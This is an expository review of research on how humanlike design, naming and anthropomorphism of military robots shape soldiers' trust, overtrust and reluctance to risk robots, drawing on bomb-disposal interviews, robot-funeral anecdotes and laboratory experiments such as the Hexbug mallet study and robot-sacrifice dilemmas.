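# Humanlike Military Robots and Soldiers' Trust in Lethal Situations

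## What humanlike design and trust mean for a soldier

Armed forces use robots to search for bombs, scout ahead, carry supplies and, in some cases, attack. Most look like small tracked vehicles or aircraft. Some have humanlike features such as a name, a voice, a face or a body with arms and legs. Soldiers often treat even the plain ones as if they had minds. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers study how this affects soldiers' decisions when lives are at stake.

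Suppose a squad stops outside a house that may contain a bomb, and the operator of its bomb disposal robot must decide whether to send the robot in. If the operator cares too much about the robot and hesitates to risk it, a person may have to go instead. The researcher Julie Carpenter had situations like this in mind when she warned, in the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (2013), that soldiers with feelings for a robot might hesitate to use it. Now suppose the robot is inside, and its software labels a figure in the back room as an armed enemy. The operator has a blurred picture and a few seconds to accept or reject the label. Here the likelier mistake is to believe the software too readily.

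### Design and anthropomorphism

Humanlike design means giving a machine features that resemble a human's, such as a body, face, voice, name or conversational manner. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or thought, to something that is not human. Anyone can check a robot's design by inspecting the robot, but because anthropomorphism happens in the observer, researchers have to ask people about it or infer it from their behavior. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that research on robots has often used one word for both, which makes it hard to tell whether an effect came from the machine's features or from the human traits people attributed to it.

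Humanlike design and the attribution of human qualities can each occur without the other. A typical bomb disposal robot is a tracked chassis with an arm and a camera, and it isn't designed to look like a person, yet soldiers have named such robots and mourned their loss. Phillips and de Visser call this emergent anthropomorphism. Conversely, a soldier may regard a robot with a head, two arms and two legs as mere equipment, which can happen when its humanlike cues are incomplete or clash with one another.

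Humanlike design, such as a face or a voice, also prompts only a first guess about what sort of thing the robot is, and the robot's behaviour then confirms or corrects that guess. Phillips and de Visser give the example of a robot with eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One person concludes that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room. A soldier could similarly see caution in a robot that stops in a doorway because it has lost its radio link.

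A commander can encourage such readings without changing the hardware. A personified robot is one that people present as if it were a person, through a name, a story or expressed feelings, whatever its shape. The tracked chassis becomes a personified robot once the sergeant introduces it as Sam, a veteran of forty missions. Attachment is an emotional bond with a machine that makes its loss or damage matter to the user. Soldiers can feel it for a truck or a rifle without attributing a mind to either, so an operator who grieves for a robot has not necessarily anthropomorphised it.

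### Why people see minds in machines

Most of this literature draws on the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). The first factor is knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to reason about unfamiliar things, especially things that have a human shape or voice or seem to belong to their own group. The second factor is the need to explain and predict behaviour. "It wants to get past me" quickly explains a machine's movement and gives some idea of what it will do next. This need grows when the thing behaves unpredictably and when a wrong prediction would have serious consequences. The third factor is the need for company, which people who lack human contact may partly satisfy with animals, gods or machines.

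Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, applies the theory to combat and expects all three factors to be strong there. Soldiers may compare a robot that moves with their squad and has a role in it to a squad member, especially when everyone's survival depends on the team's cohesion. Machine learning software is opaque, and a soldier whose safety depends on it has good reason to want an explanation of what it does. Fear and isolation also increase soldiers' need for company.

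The theory also suggests that some soldiers will be less inclined to see robots as humanlike. A soldier in a close squad already has company, which should weaken the third factor. An operator who has spent months repairing a robot can reason from knowledge of that machine and has less need to compare it to a human. Phillips and de Visser likewise expect familiarity with a robot's workings to limit how far people attribute human qualities to it. The theory would therefore apply most clearly to a lone sentry with a new and opaque system. It fits experienced bomb technicians among friends less well, although they are the soldiers best known for bonding with robots. Johnson acknowledges that unclassified military studies are scarce and that much of the argument is speculative, drawing mainly on research with civilians.

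Training may not stop soldiers from responding to a robot as if it were alive, because people can do so while knowing that it is not. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, separate explicit anthropomorphism, which shows in what people say and judge, from implicit anthropomorphism, which shows in fast reactions they may not notice. They expect the implicit kind to matter most in what they call hot situations, where soldiers face direct danger and must act at once on what they see. In cold situations, such as intelligence work at a desk, they expect little effect. If they are right, an officer who approves a strike from a command post is less open to this influence than a soldier standing beside the robot, even when the same life is at stake. However, their argument is philosophical, and they did not test it on soldiers. It also supports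 their side of an open dispute over whether military robots should look human, since they think humanlike cues help teams coordinate quickly.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. A soldier who watches a robot perform at a trade show may be impressed by it, but is not vulnerable because he or she has nothing to lose if it fails.

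Trust is an attitude toward a machine, while reliance is what a person does with it, such as following its advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust helps to form an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. A soldier may trust a robot's map but have no free hand to open it, or distrust the map but follow it out of exhaustion or because an officer gave the order. Trust, they write, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what someone would do under fire.

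Overtrust means trusting or relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error, and their example is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibrated trust matches how well the machine performs the task at hand.

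Suppose a robot identifies armed people correctly nine times in ten by daylight and six times in ten in smoke. A soldier who usually accepts its labels by day and looks for other evidence in smoke has calibrated trust. A soldier who accepts them just as readily in smoke overtrusts the robot there. In Lee and See's terms, this second soldier's trust has poor resolution, because it changes little when the robot's capability changes a lot. A single bad outcome doesn't prove overtrust, since the robot is wrong once in ten times even by day, and a soldier who sensibly follows it will sometimes be wrong too. Deferring to the robot despite contrary evidence is a better sign of overtrust, and *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes such deference as automation bias.

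Holding back means not using a robot, or delaying its use, to spare it from a dangerous task it was built for. An operator who holds back may think the robot is excellent at its job, though the choice can look like distrust to an onlooker because the robot stays in the truck either way. More trust would not solve the problem, and trust that comes with affection could make it worse.

### Trusting equipment and trusting comrades

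The philosopher David Danks (2016) argues in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* that the word "trust" covers two different relations. He says he trusts his computer because he knows how it will behave, including when it will break down, and trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs, values and personality. He stops trusting the computer as soon as it surprises him, but understanding a person's values gives some idea of what they will do even in a situation that neither of you has met before.

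In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks apply the distinction to the battlefield. Soldiers need only what Roff and Danks call thin trust in equipment. A rifle has to be predictable and reliable, and the reasons for what it does are purely mechanical. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because battle changes quickly and training can't cover every situation. When the plan fails, each soldier must be able to predict what the others will do from knowing why they act.

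An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Roff and Danks consider an advanced type that also responds to changes in its surroundings and plans beyond its immediate goal. Its user cannot trust it like a rifle, because it may do something new even in a familiar setting, or like a comrade, because it has no human beliefs or desires. In an interview for Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gave the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order does not know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy brings less trust, at least for the weapons they expected in the near future.

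The argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon. A munition that circles an area and dives at any radar of one particular type selects its own target, but a soldier could still trust it thinly, as equipment, if the radars in the area are known. Not everyone accepts that soldiers need thick trust in a machine. RUSI, a British defence think tank, defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour, without reference to the machine's intentions or morality, though it adds that reliability will not produce trust unless command structures and military culture also change. Predictability is enough if testing can cover the situations a weapon will meet. Otherwise, the user needs some understanding of what the system prioritises, which Roff and Danks think armies do not yet provide.

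They suggest three ways to provide it, which could be combined. Each weapon could have a specialist handler, as a military dog does. The weapon could train with the whole unit, either from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Weapons could also be developed and bought in a new way, so that everyone involved understands them. Official guidance has moved partly in this direction. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion tool for British defence projects, links the argument to rules that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, which require qualified staff, explainable systems and continuous assessment. Those rules would help a soldier predict a system, but it is less clear that they would help the soldier understand it as one understands a comrade.

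A humanlike robot with a face and a calm voice encourages the soldier to fill this gap by supplying the missing reasons: it is being careful, it has seen something, or it would not fire on a child. The software may contain nothing that corresponds to these reasons. The soldier would then trust the robot as they would a comrade, but without the knowledge that justifies trusting a comrade.

### Four decisions

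Researchers who want to see what soldiers do with such machines have looked mainly at four decisions.

| Decision | What the person does | Possible mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Following a robot's advice | Accepts or rejects its recommendation, for example that a figure is an enemy | Accepting wrong advice; rejecting right advice |
| Exposing the robot to danger | Sends it in, delays, or sends a person | Holding back at a human's expense; wasting a robot the unit still needs |
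| Approving lethal force | Authorises a strike, or activates an autonomous weapon | Approving a wrongful killing; refusing when comrades need protection |
| Firing at something humanlike | Shoots or hesitates when the target has a human form | Hesitating before a dangerous machine; taking a person for a machine |

A result about one of these decisions does not carry over to another, partly because each depends on a different quality that people attribute to the robot. Someone who credits a robot with good judgement has a reason to follow its advice, while someone who thinks it can suffer has a reason to keep it out of danger and may still think its judgement poor. Phillips and de Visser hold that faces suggest feelings and moral sense, while arms and legs suggest physical ability. A design change could therefore affect one decision without affecting another.

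A soldier can also trust some of a robot's functions and not others. He may trust its arm to lift a shell but not its camera to tell a rifle from a shovel, and Lee and See count this functional specificity as part of trusting well. Approving lethal force also differs from taking advice in its timing. With an autonomous weapon, the human decides before the weapon starts, so there may be no recommendation to check, and Danks warned in Increment that the user may be unable to recall the weapon afterwards. Firing at a humanlike robot may involve no trust, since the robot may belong to the enemy. Its form still matters if it makes a soldier slower to shoot, or careless about shooting at forms that turn out to be people.

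The setting also limits the evidence. A student who approves a simulated strike by pressing a key risks neither death nor a court martial, so the vulnerability in the definition of trust is mostly absent. As behaviour, the key press is better evidence of trust than a stated opinion, but it still differs from a soldier's decision to approve a real strike.

### The Godspeed questionnaire

To learn whether anthropomorphism influenced a decision, researchers also need to know how the person saw the robot. Several studies use the Godspeed questionnaire for this. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety of robots* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) introduced the questionnaire to make results from different laboratories comparable. It has five scales, one for each concept in the title, and respondents rate the robot from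 one to five between pairs of opposite words. The anthropomorphism scale has five pairs: fake or natural, machinelike or humanlike, unconscious or conscious, artificial or lifelike, and moving rigidly or moving elegantly. Researchers commonly average the five answers. None of the scales measures trust, and the perceived safety scale measures how anxious or calm the respondent feels rather than whether the robot is safe to rely on.

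Phillips and de Visser point out that the anthropomorphism scale mixes questions about appearance with questions about attributed traits, which makes it harder to separate the robot's design from the observer's perception. A respondent who sees a robot with a very human body but considers it wholly unconscious might give scores of 4, 5, 1, 4 and 1. Another who sees a plain machine that seems conscious might give 3, 1, 5, 3 and 3. Both sets of scores average 3, so the average doesn't distinguish between these very different perceptions. The pair "artificial or lifelike" also appears in the animacy scale, so the anthropomorphism and animacy scores are bound to overlap.

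Bartneck and colleagues report that answers on the anthropomorphism scale scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on a standard measure of internal consistency, where 0.7 is the usual minimum. Items can draw consistent answers and still measure more than one thing. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), a review of the questionnaire by specialists in robot research, rates its development at only 23 per cent and finds no test of validity and no factor analysis, which would show whether the items form the intended groups. Bartneck and colleagues also acknowledged the limits of questionnaires, which people fill in after the event, perhaps giving the answer that seems socially acceptable. They thought observed behaviour was a much more reliable guide to how someone perceives a robot.

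## Bomb disposal robots that soldiers named and mourned

The best-known evidence that soldiers bond with robots comes from American bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, whose operators steered tracked robots such as the TALON by remote control. For her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US service members and veterans about how they felt about the robots they worked with every day. All were trained in explosive ordnance disposal, the military's term for bomb disposal. They were 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, and had served 13 years on average.

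Carpenter sought anyone who had worked with ground robots in the military, offering $35 for an interview of about an hour. She advertised on Facebook and LinkedIn, e-mailed ordnance companies, and left fliers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee shops near bases. Her first contacts happened to work in bomb disposal and led her to others who did, so all 23 interviewees came from that field. She met nine of them in person and spoke to 14 over Skype. She and a colleague then read the transcripts separately, looking for recurring themes. She did not watch any team at work. People with a good robot story may also have been more likely to volunteer, and she warns against generalising from such a small group.

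### What the operators said about their robots

Everyone Carpenter asked to define a robot called it a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical, but many then talked about their own robot as something more. A sergeant she calls Brady (she changed the names of people and robots) had a TALON robot named Elly. He coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while using it to take explosives apart, washed it down after missions, and described the team's robots as "kind of part of the family, almost". Wade named his robot Fido because he looked after it as he would a dog. A colleague named Edison called his robot Ed.

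Others saw the robot more as part of themselves than as a companion. David, a 22-year-old sergeant, called it "an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine, was partly joking when he said you could tell an operator's attitude from the way the robot worked.

Whether a robot got a name depended partly on the team. Jed, a senior Navy technician, had served with a younger team whose pranksters named their robots and with an older one where the idea never came up. He also recalled that the married men's robots were male and the two single men's were female. Connor's crew of three slept in their truck five or six nights a week, with the TALON in the aisle between them. The junior member named it Danielle so he would "have a woman to cuddle with at night". The story fits the idea that people see human qualities in machines when they lack company, although Connor told it as a joke that kept up morale.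 After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the crew voted on a name for the replacement.

By their own account, the operators did not overtrust robots because they had named them or grown fond of them. Aaron, an Army technician, said that if his team felt anything towards a robot it was usually "anger and frustration". The robots lost their radio link, and occasionally one would spin in circles for no reason he could find. Mino, from the Air Force, never had much confidence in his. Carpenter concluded that her interviewees might treat a robot socially, but did not judge its abilities as they would a person's. She calls the mixture of fondness, reliance and irritation the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma".

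Their feelings about losing a robot were similarly mixed. Ben, from the Air Force, described "a sense of loss", but far less than he would feel if a friend were hurt. He remembered a colleague who brought the wreck of his robot back to base. The next day a sign appeared with the man's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Jed was angry, first of all because his team had lost a capability and he was now a step closer to having to leave the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy about the "poor little fella" that had "given its life to save you", and glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team.

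Carpenter also asked participants how they made decisions when a robot was in immediate danger. Rashad, an Army sergeant, said that teams use robots "because they're expendable". Brady answered "yes and no". If his team did not know what pulling on some part of a bomb would do, they sent the robot, because losing it was "much better than a human being". But each robot had its quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another's. Carpenter writes in her summary that participants said danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Brady's answer is less clear-cut, although the reluctance he admitted to was practical. Carpenter also acknowledges that she learned less from her interviews about decisions than about feelings.

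Publicity for the research, such as *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, gave more weight to the danger that soldiers might hesitate. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented the possibility described in its title as Carpenter's conclusion. The worry is reasonable, but it did not come from what the operators told her.

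### How such a team might receive a humanoid

Carpenter studied tracked robots partly because she expected humanoid ones to follow. She quotes a US Army statement of what bomb disposal teams needed, which described a humanoid that could climb narrow stairs and ladders and open hatches. Her participants' robots were nothing like this, so her view of how a team would receive one is a forecast. She thought that legs, natural speech and long periods of close work could make people more likely to treat a robot as a person or an animal, and that other choices in design and training could make them less likely to. A humanlike body might therefore be more practical but also cause more confusion about whether the robot was a tool or a teammate.

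When Carpenter asked the technicians to describe a perfect robot, some wanted humanlike hands and better sight and hearing. Jed even asked for a "full human avatar", which he explained as "me with remote control". He wanted a human body to control himself, but he still wanted human teammates. Carpenter cites research suggesting that people more readily treat a robot as an extension of themselves when it looks less human. If that holds for bomb technicians, an operator might find it harder to think of a humanoid robot as his own hands and easier to think of it as someone he was sending into danger.

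### The robot funerals

The most famous story about these robots is that soldiers in Iraq buried one with a 21-gun salute. It surfaced in September 2013, after PBS NewsHour reported on Carpenter's interviews. Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* recounts that the report set off discussions on Reddit, where military users told their own stories. Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* (2013) quoted two of these users. One mourned a robot called Boomer and said that the Mahdi Army, an Iraqi militia, had destroyed it. The other offered condolences and said that a different robot had received a "full burial detail with 21 gun salute".

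Later writers merged the two robots. Gorvett (2018), in *How humans bond with robot colleagues*, says Boomer received the salute, a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star, and sets the funeral at the Taji base in 2013. González (2022), in *Requiem for a War Robot*, an excerpt from an anthropologist's book, adds an open grave, a bugler and a temperature of 114 degrees, but names no witness. The base and the medals may come from parts of the Reddit discussion that Slate did not quote. The 2013 date is almost certainly wrong, since American forces had withdrawn from Iraq in December 2011, and 2013 is when the veterans wrote their posts. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* had turned the story into a general custom, describing multiple robots that had received Purple Hearts and salutes.

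The account of the salute comes from an anonymous post, but it is believable because soldiers were honouring robots well before 2013. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) described soldiers giving scout robots names, honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts" (the article's quotation marks). *The Hurt Blocker* (Macmillan, 2010) describes a robot named Gordon that went to Iraq in the summer of 2007 and came back in a box within three months, and quotes what a soldier wrote about its last days. Macmillan writes that many other destroyed robots came back draped in American flags, with letters. Such ceremonies show that soldiers wanted to mark a loss. Some of the soldiers were probably joking, as Ben's colleagues were with their sign, though a joke can also express real feeling. The ceremonies took place after the robots had already gone into danger.

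### The colonel and the mine-clearing robot

In another well-known story, an officer did act to spare a robot. Hoijtink and Tröstl retell it in *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, drawing on a 2007 Washington Post article by Joel Garreau. At an Army test site in the Arizona desert, a robot about five feet long, built like a stick insect, walked around setting off landmines. It lost a leg with each explosion, got up and went on, until it was dragging itself on its last leg. The colonel in command then stopped the test, calling it "inhumane".

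New Atlas (2007) identifies the builder as Mark Tilden, a roboticist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, and there is good evidence that he designed such machines. His paper *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines* (1995) proposed cheap, solar-powered walking robots that would clear mines by stepping on them. A 40-pound robot would put more than 80 pounds on a leg with each stride, enough to trigger a standard mine, and would keep walking after it lost limbs. The Independent later reported that Tilden was negotiating a contract for his robots to clear unexploded munitions from an Army testing range. A test like the one in the story is therefore plausible, but Tilden's paper does not describe one. The colonel, whom Hoijtink and Tröstl do not name, is known only through the newspaper story and its retellings.

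Even if every detail of the story is true, the colonel did not have to weigh the robot against a person, because he was watching a demonstration and stopping it did not send a soldier into a minefield. The story is better evidence about what provokes pity. Watching the robot struggle on with missing legs was apparently enough to provoke it, although the robot had no human features and, as Tilden wrote, such machines were not intelligent enough to "understand" that they were in a minefield.

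### Do soldiers take risks for robots?

Several writers have gone further and said that soldiers put themselves in danger to protect robots. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2007) claimed that troops in Iraq treated the robots as "one of the team" and gave them covering fire. In an interview with another outlet, reported by Vice, the defence analyst Peter Singer said that some troops had risked their lives to save the machines. He also described a soldier who tearfully brought in a wrecked robot and asked the repair workshop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Scooby-Doo was a real robot, destroyed by a roadside bomb in Iraq, and its remains are in the offices of its maker, iRobot, according to the website of Singer's book, *Wired for War*. But the soldier's tears, like the funerals, came after the loss, and the claim that soldiers risked their lives includes no place, date or name.

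Researchers have sometimes repeated the idea on weak grounds. *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023) cites Carpenter's dissertation as anecdotal evidence that empathy might lead soldiers to endanger themselves to save their robots. But Carpenter's interviewees told her the opposite about their decisions. The article opens with a quotation from Brady, who said in the same conversation that he would send the robot before a human.

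A soldier's grief for a robot doesn't show that he hesitated to risk it. In the interviews, Jed said his affection grew as a robot did more of the work that could have killed or injured him. This suggests that he became fond of it out of gratitude, because he kept sending it into danger in his place. Such gratitude could eventually make an operator reluctant to risk a robot.

Soldiers also have good reasons to protect a robot that they feel nothing for. When one breaks down near a bomb, a person often has to deal with the bomb instead. According to University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says*, that person is usually the team leader, in a protective suit, and the operator may feel responsible for the failure. An operator who steers the robot carefully around a suspicious patch of ground may therefore be protecting his team leader. A squad that needs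 the robot for the next suspicious object has the same reason to give it covering fire. Wade, too, kept Fido clean, charged and safely stowed because "if something happened to the robot, well then, it was your turn".

The operators' denials are also limited as evidence. Bomb technicians take pride in clear judgement, and few would want to tell a researcher that they had endangered a colleague for the sake of a machine. They were also recalling missions that might have happened years earlier. Most importantly, they were describing an easy choice, between a robot and a human life. Suppose instead that Brady can pull a wire at once and probably lose Elly, or spend ten more minutes finding a safer angle while his team waits on an exposed street. If he takes the ten minutes for Elly's sake, he is holding back, but he may sincerely remember it as good technique, so an interview would probably not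 reveal it.

Soldiers have long treated other equipment in similar ways. González notes that British, German, French and Russian troops of the twentieth century talked about tanks, aircraft and ships as if they were people, and Carpenter mentions that people name tanks and rifles after their partners. Tank crews still took their named tanks into battle, so a name painted on a robot is weak evidence that its operator will keep it out of danger. Robots may still be a special case. In the Center for the Study of the Drone's interview *The Professor of Robot Love*, Carpenter points out that a robot moves and does tasks that people or animals would otherwise do, and her interviewees did not use such human language about their other everyday tools. However, Jed's comparison was with a hammer and a wrench. The dissertation does not make the fairer comparison with a truck that had carried the team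 through several ambushes.

Seeing a personality in a robot can even lead soldiers to destroy it. A Marine told González about an "obnoxious" robot that accelerated for no reason, steered unpredictably and drove into ditches next to suspected bombs. His team eventually drove it over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose. Another Marine described a robot that had survived so many bombs that his unit drew tattoos on it with marker pens. As the story went, each man took home a tattooed piece after it was destroyed. Because the disliked robot worked badly and the loved one worked well, neither story can show whether the soldiers' feelings or the robot's usefulness decided how they treated it.

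Sandry, a communication scholar at Curtin University, considers some of this behaviour helpful. She argues that a "tempered" anthropomorphism helps people communicate with machinelike robots, provided they remember how different the robot is from a person. Carpenter's interviewees fit this description, since they joked with their robots and complained about the radio link in the same conversation. But they were experienced specialists using simple remote-controlled machines, and a conscript with a more autonomous robot might find the balance harder to keep. Interviews with Americans from 2011 also cannot establish how Ukrainian crews regard the ground robots they use in a very different war.

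To separate the effect of affection from that of usefulness, a researcher would need to give operators two equally good robots, only one of which they were fond of, and see which one they sent to the bomb. Armies could also check mission records for whether teams with a named robot waited longer before sending it, and how often a person went instead.

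## Experiments on sacrificing a humanlike robot

*He who hesitates is lost (...in thoughts over a robot)* (Wen, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar comparison in a computer simulation. The research team included James Wen of the US Air Force Academy and Mark Billinghurst, a computer scientist at the University of South Australia. Participants carried out various tasks with a robot that they could lose. The researchers personified the robot for only one of two groups and measured how willing people in each were to put it in danger.

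In a companion paper, *Band of brothers and bolts* (2018), the team explained why they followed people's actions over time. Earlier experimenters had measured empathy at the end of a trial, so they could not tell a passing reaction from a change in behaviour that might affect a mission.

Participants with the personified robot were 12 per cent less likely to put it at risk of destruction, according to the University of South Australia (2019). They were also more sensitive to the robot's health and to the possibility of seeing it "killed".

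"Twelve per cent less likely" probably means a relative fall, as it does in ordinary usage, but it could mean a fall of 12 percentage points. The university's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, which would settle the matter. The two readings differ more when the starting rate is low. If people sent the plain robot into danger on 20 of every 100 occasions, a relative fall would reduce that to about 18, while a fall in percentage points would reduce it to 8. If they sent it on 90, the results would be about 79 and 78.

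The announcement also omits the number of participants, their occupations and how the researchers personified the robot. Billinghurst draws conclusions about military personnel from the result, and an air force academy has easy access to cadets, but calling the participants cadets would be a guess. The team described the findings in the companion paper as preliminary. The result also concerns a personified robot, so it is not evidence about the effects of arms, legs or faces.

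How participants spared the robot may matter more than the 12 per cent. Billinghurst said that participants with a personified robot took on more work themselves, were willing to take more personal risks and would stop before endangering it. This is holding back in the full sense, since the extra work and risk fell on a human. Yet people who used the robot little or not at all worked harder and achieved about as much overall as those who used it, so a commander who looked only at whether missions succeeded would not have noticed a problem.

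The similar achievement is weaker evidence than the 12 per cent, because it compares people who chose to use the robot with people who chose not to, and the second group may have been better or keener players. Extra effort can also make up for an idle robot only to a point, and the companion paper warns that empathy may affect the ability to fulfil a mission. A bomb technician in a protective suit has less effort to spare than a participant working at a computer for an hour, and he faces real personal risk.

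Participants may have spared the personified robot because they expected it to be more useful later, so even a reliable figure would not prove that they felt anything for it. People who play computer games often protect named characters for this reason, much as a squad gives covering fire to a robot it will need again.

### Hesitating to strike a toy robot

An earlier experiment offers a way to tell compassion from concern for something valuable. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, recruited 101 people aged 18 to 57 through university mailing lists. Each participant watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that resembles an insect. The experimenter then fixed the toy to a board, produced a mallet and, without prior warning, told the participant to strike it. The researchers filmed the participants and timed the delay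 between the end of the instruction and the blow. They recorded a refusal as one second longer than the longest delay measured.

Some participants first read a short text about Frank, who was friendly but easily distracted, liked the colour red and had been excited since he played with some other bugs. Others read that "this object" had been around the laboratory for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly since. The rest read nothing. In each group, some people saw the toy scuttling about beforehand and others saw it lying still.

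Participants who had read about Frank took an average of 5.4 seconds to strike, compared with 3.5 seconds for those who had read nothing. But those who had read about "this object" took 6.1 seconds, so the delay apparently did not depend on a name and a personality. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, on tests that checked only for a longer delay. No group read a dull technical text about the toy, so reading anything about it may have been enough to slow people down.

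The stories made a clear difference only when the toy lay still. People who had been given a story then hesitated for an average of 6.5 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for people who had not. When the toy had been moving, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Darling and her co-authors had expected movement to increase hesitation, but overall it did not. They suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements fell short of what the story had led people to expect. If the second explanation is right, a story about a military robot may lose its effect once soldiers see the robot make similarly simple movements.

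Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire that included a scale of empathic concern, a person's general tendency to feel compassion for others. The half who scored higher on this scale waited 6.4 seconds before striking, and the other half waited 3.6. Among participants who saw a motionless toy and had read a story, the more compassionate hesitated longer. Without a story, the relation was weak and slightly negative.

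This pattern makes it unlikely that compassionate people are merely slower to hit things. It also counts against the idea that participants were all just protecting something valuable, because compassion should not make a toy seem more expensive. Some participants described feeling sympathy. One felt for Frank because they had both been at the laboratory for only a few months. However, the comparison of story and no story rests on about fifty people, and Darling and colleagues singled out the motionless toy after they had seen the results.

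### A robot or a group of injured people

Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019), in *Saving the robot or the human?*, asked adults to imagine that they could save a group of injured people from dying by sacrificing one individual. Depending on the version, that individual was a human, a robot with a humanlike body or a robot that was plainly a machine. If the participant did nothing, the individual would be unharmed and the group would die.

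The researchers also had some participants read a neutral story about the individual beforehand, while others read one that gave it human qualities, such as compassion or its own experiences and thoughts. *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), an announcement by LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers worked, reports that people became less willing to sacrifice the robot the more the researchers had humanised it. It adds that "many" participants were ready to sacrifice the injured people instead.

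"Many" could mean a tenth of the participants or more than half. If 95 per cent would sacrifice the plain machine and 85 per cent would sacrifice the robot with feelings, the story would have tripled the share who let the people die, although a large majority would still have saved them. *Caring About Robots* (2019), an essay on the experiments, reports that participants sacrificed robots more readily than humans and that some refused to sacrifice a robot. Neither account contains sample sizes or percentages, so neither shows whether most people sacrificed the humanised robot. When Science Daily ran the headline "Robot saved, people take the hit", The Outline called it an overstatement.

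The published accounts also differ about appearance. *Caring About Robots* reports that participants were less likely to sacrifice robots that looked human. Schömbs and colleagues, in their review of the experiment, stress that the humanising story had its effect regardless of what the individual looked like. Both accounts can be true if appearance and story each made some difference. The story is more worrying for an army than appearance, because a unit can tell such a story about any tracked robot it already owns.

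Nijssen's team ran a second experiment to find out which human qualities mattered. In one story the robot had agency, meaning it could act on its own initiative, and in another it had feelings. Feelings made participants more reluctant to sacrifice the robot than agency did. A robot that plans its own route through a building may therefore be easier to send to a bomb than a simpler one that seems afraid. This may be because when a robot stirs an emotion in people, they think less about the fact that it is just a robot, as *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* suggests.

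A robot can also express feelings without any story. Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, asked people to shake a robot violently. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that participants were more likely to feel guilty if the robot made a crying sound or enlarged its eyes to look sad, though they could feel guilty and still keep shaking it.

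The people in Nijssen's dilemma were anonymous strangers, whereas a soldier who spares a robot usually endangers a comrade or himself. In IO+'s *A 'sweet' robot?*, an article on her later work, Nijssen said that adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but that the same appearance made them distrust it when their own lives needed saving. A soldier might feel sorry for a humanoid robot and still not want to depend on it. That would fit the bomb technicians who were fond of their robots but did not have much confidence in them.

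### When humanlike features made little difference

The dilemma and the mallet both confront people with a robot's destruction, something they rarely think about. In their online experiment, *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs and her co-authors tested whether humanlike design also increases empathy in ordinary cooperation. They recruited mainly from a university's pool of volunteers and analysed the answers of 180 people aged 18 to 44. Each participant solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which means moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With six disks it takes 63 moves, and a robot in a video showed each one.

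Half of the participants worked with Pepper, a robot with a head, arms and hands, and half with Panda, an industrial robot arm. Within each half, some read that the robot was called Charlie, liked helping people and had just enjoyed board games with his robot friends. Others read about its sensors and joints. Afterward, participants could thank the robot in a guestbook, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or do neither. The researchers counted thanking the robot and signing the petition as acts of empathy.

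Neither the robot's body nor the story made a significant difference to this choice. Of the 90 people who worked with Pepper, 59 did something for the robot, compared with 52 of the 90 who worked with the industrial arm. Of the people given the story about Charlie, 57 did something for the robot, compared with 54 of those given the technical description. Most people in every group thought of the robot more as a tool than as a team member.

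The story may have failed because it was too weak. People who read about Charlie did not rate the robot as more humanlike than the others did, although several used his name and mentioned his friends in their comments. The story also gave Charlie nothing to be sad or afraid about, unlike the descriptions in Nijssen's second experiment. Average scores on an empathy questionnaire were slightly higher for Pepper and for Charlie, but the researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect only a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. When they later analysed only the six questions about recognising and sharing the robot's feelings, Pepper scored significantly higher than the arm.

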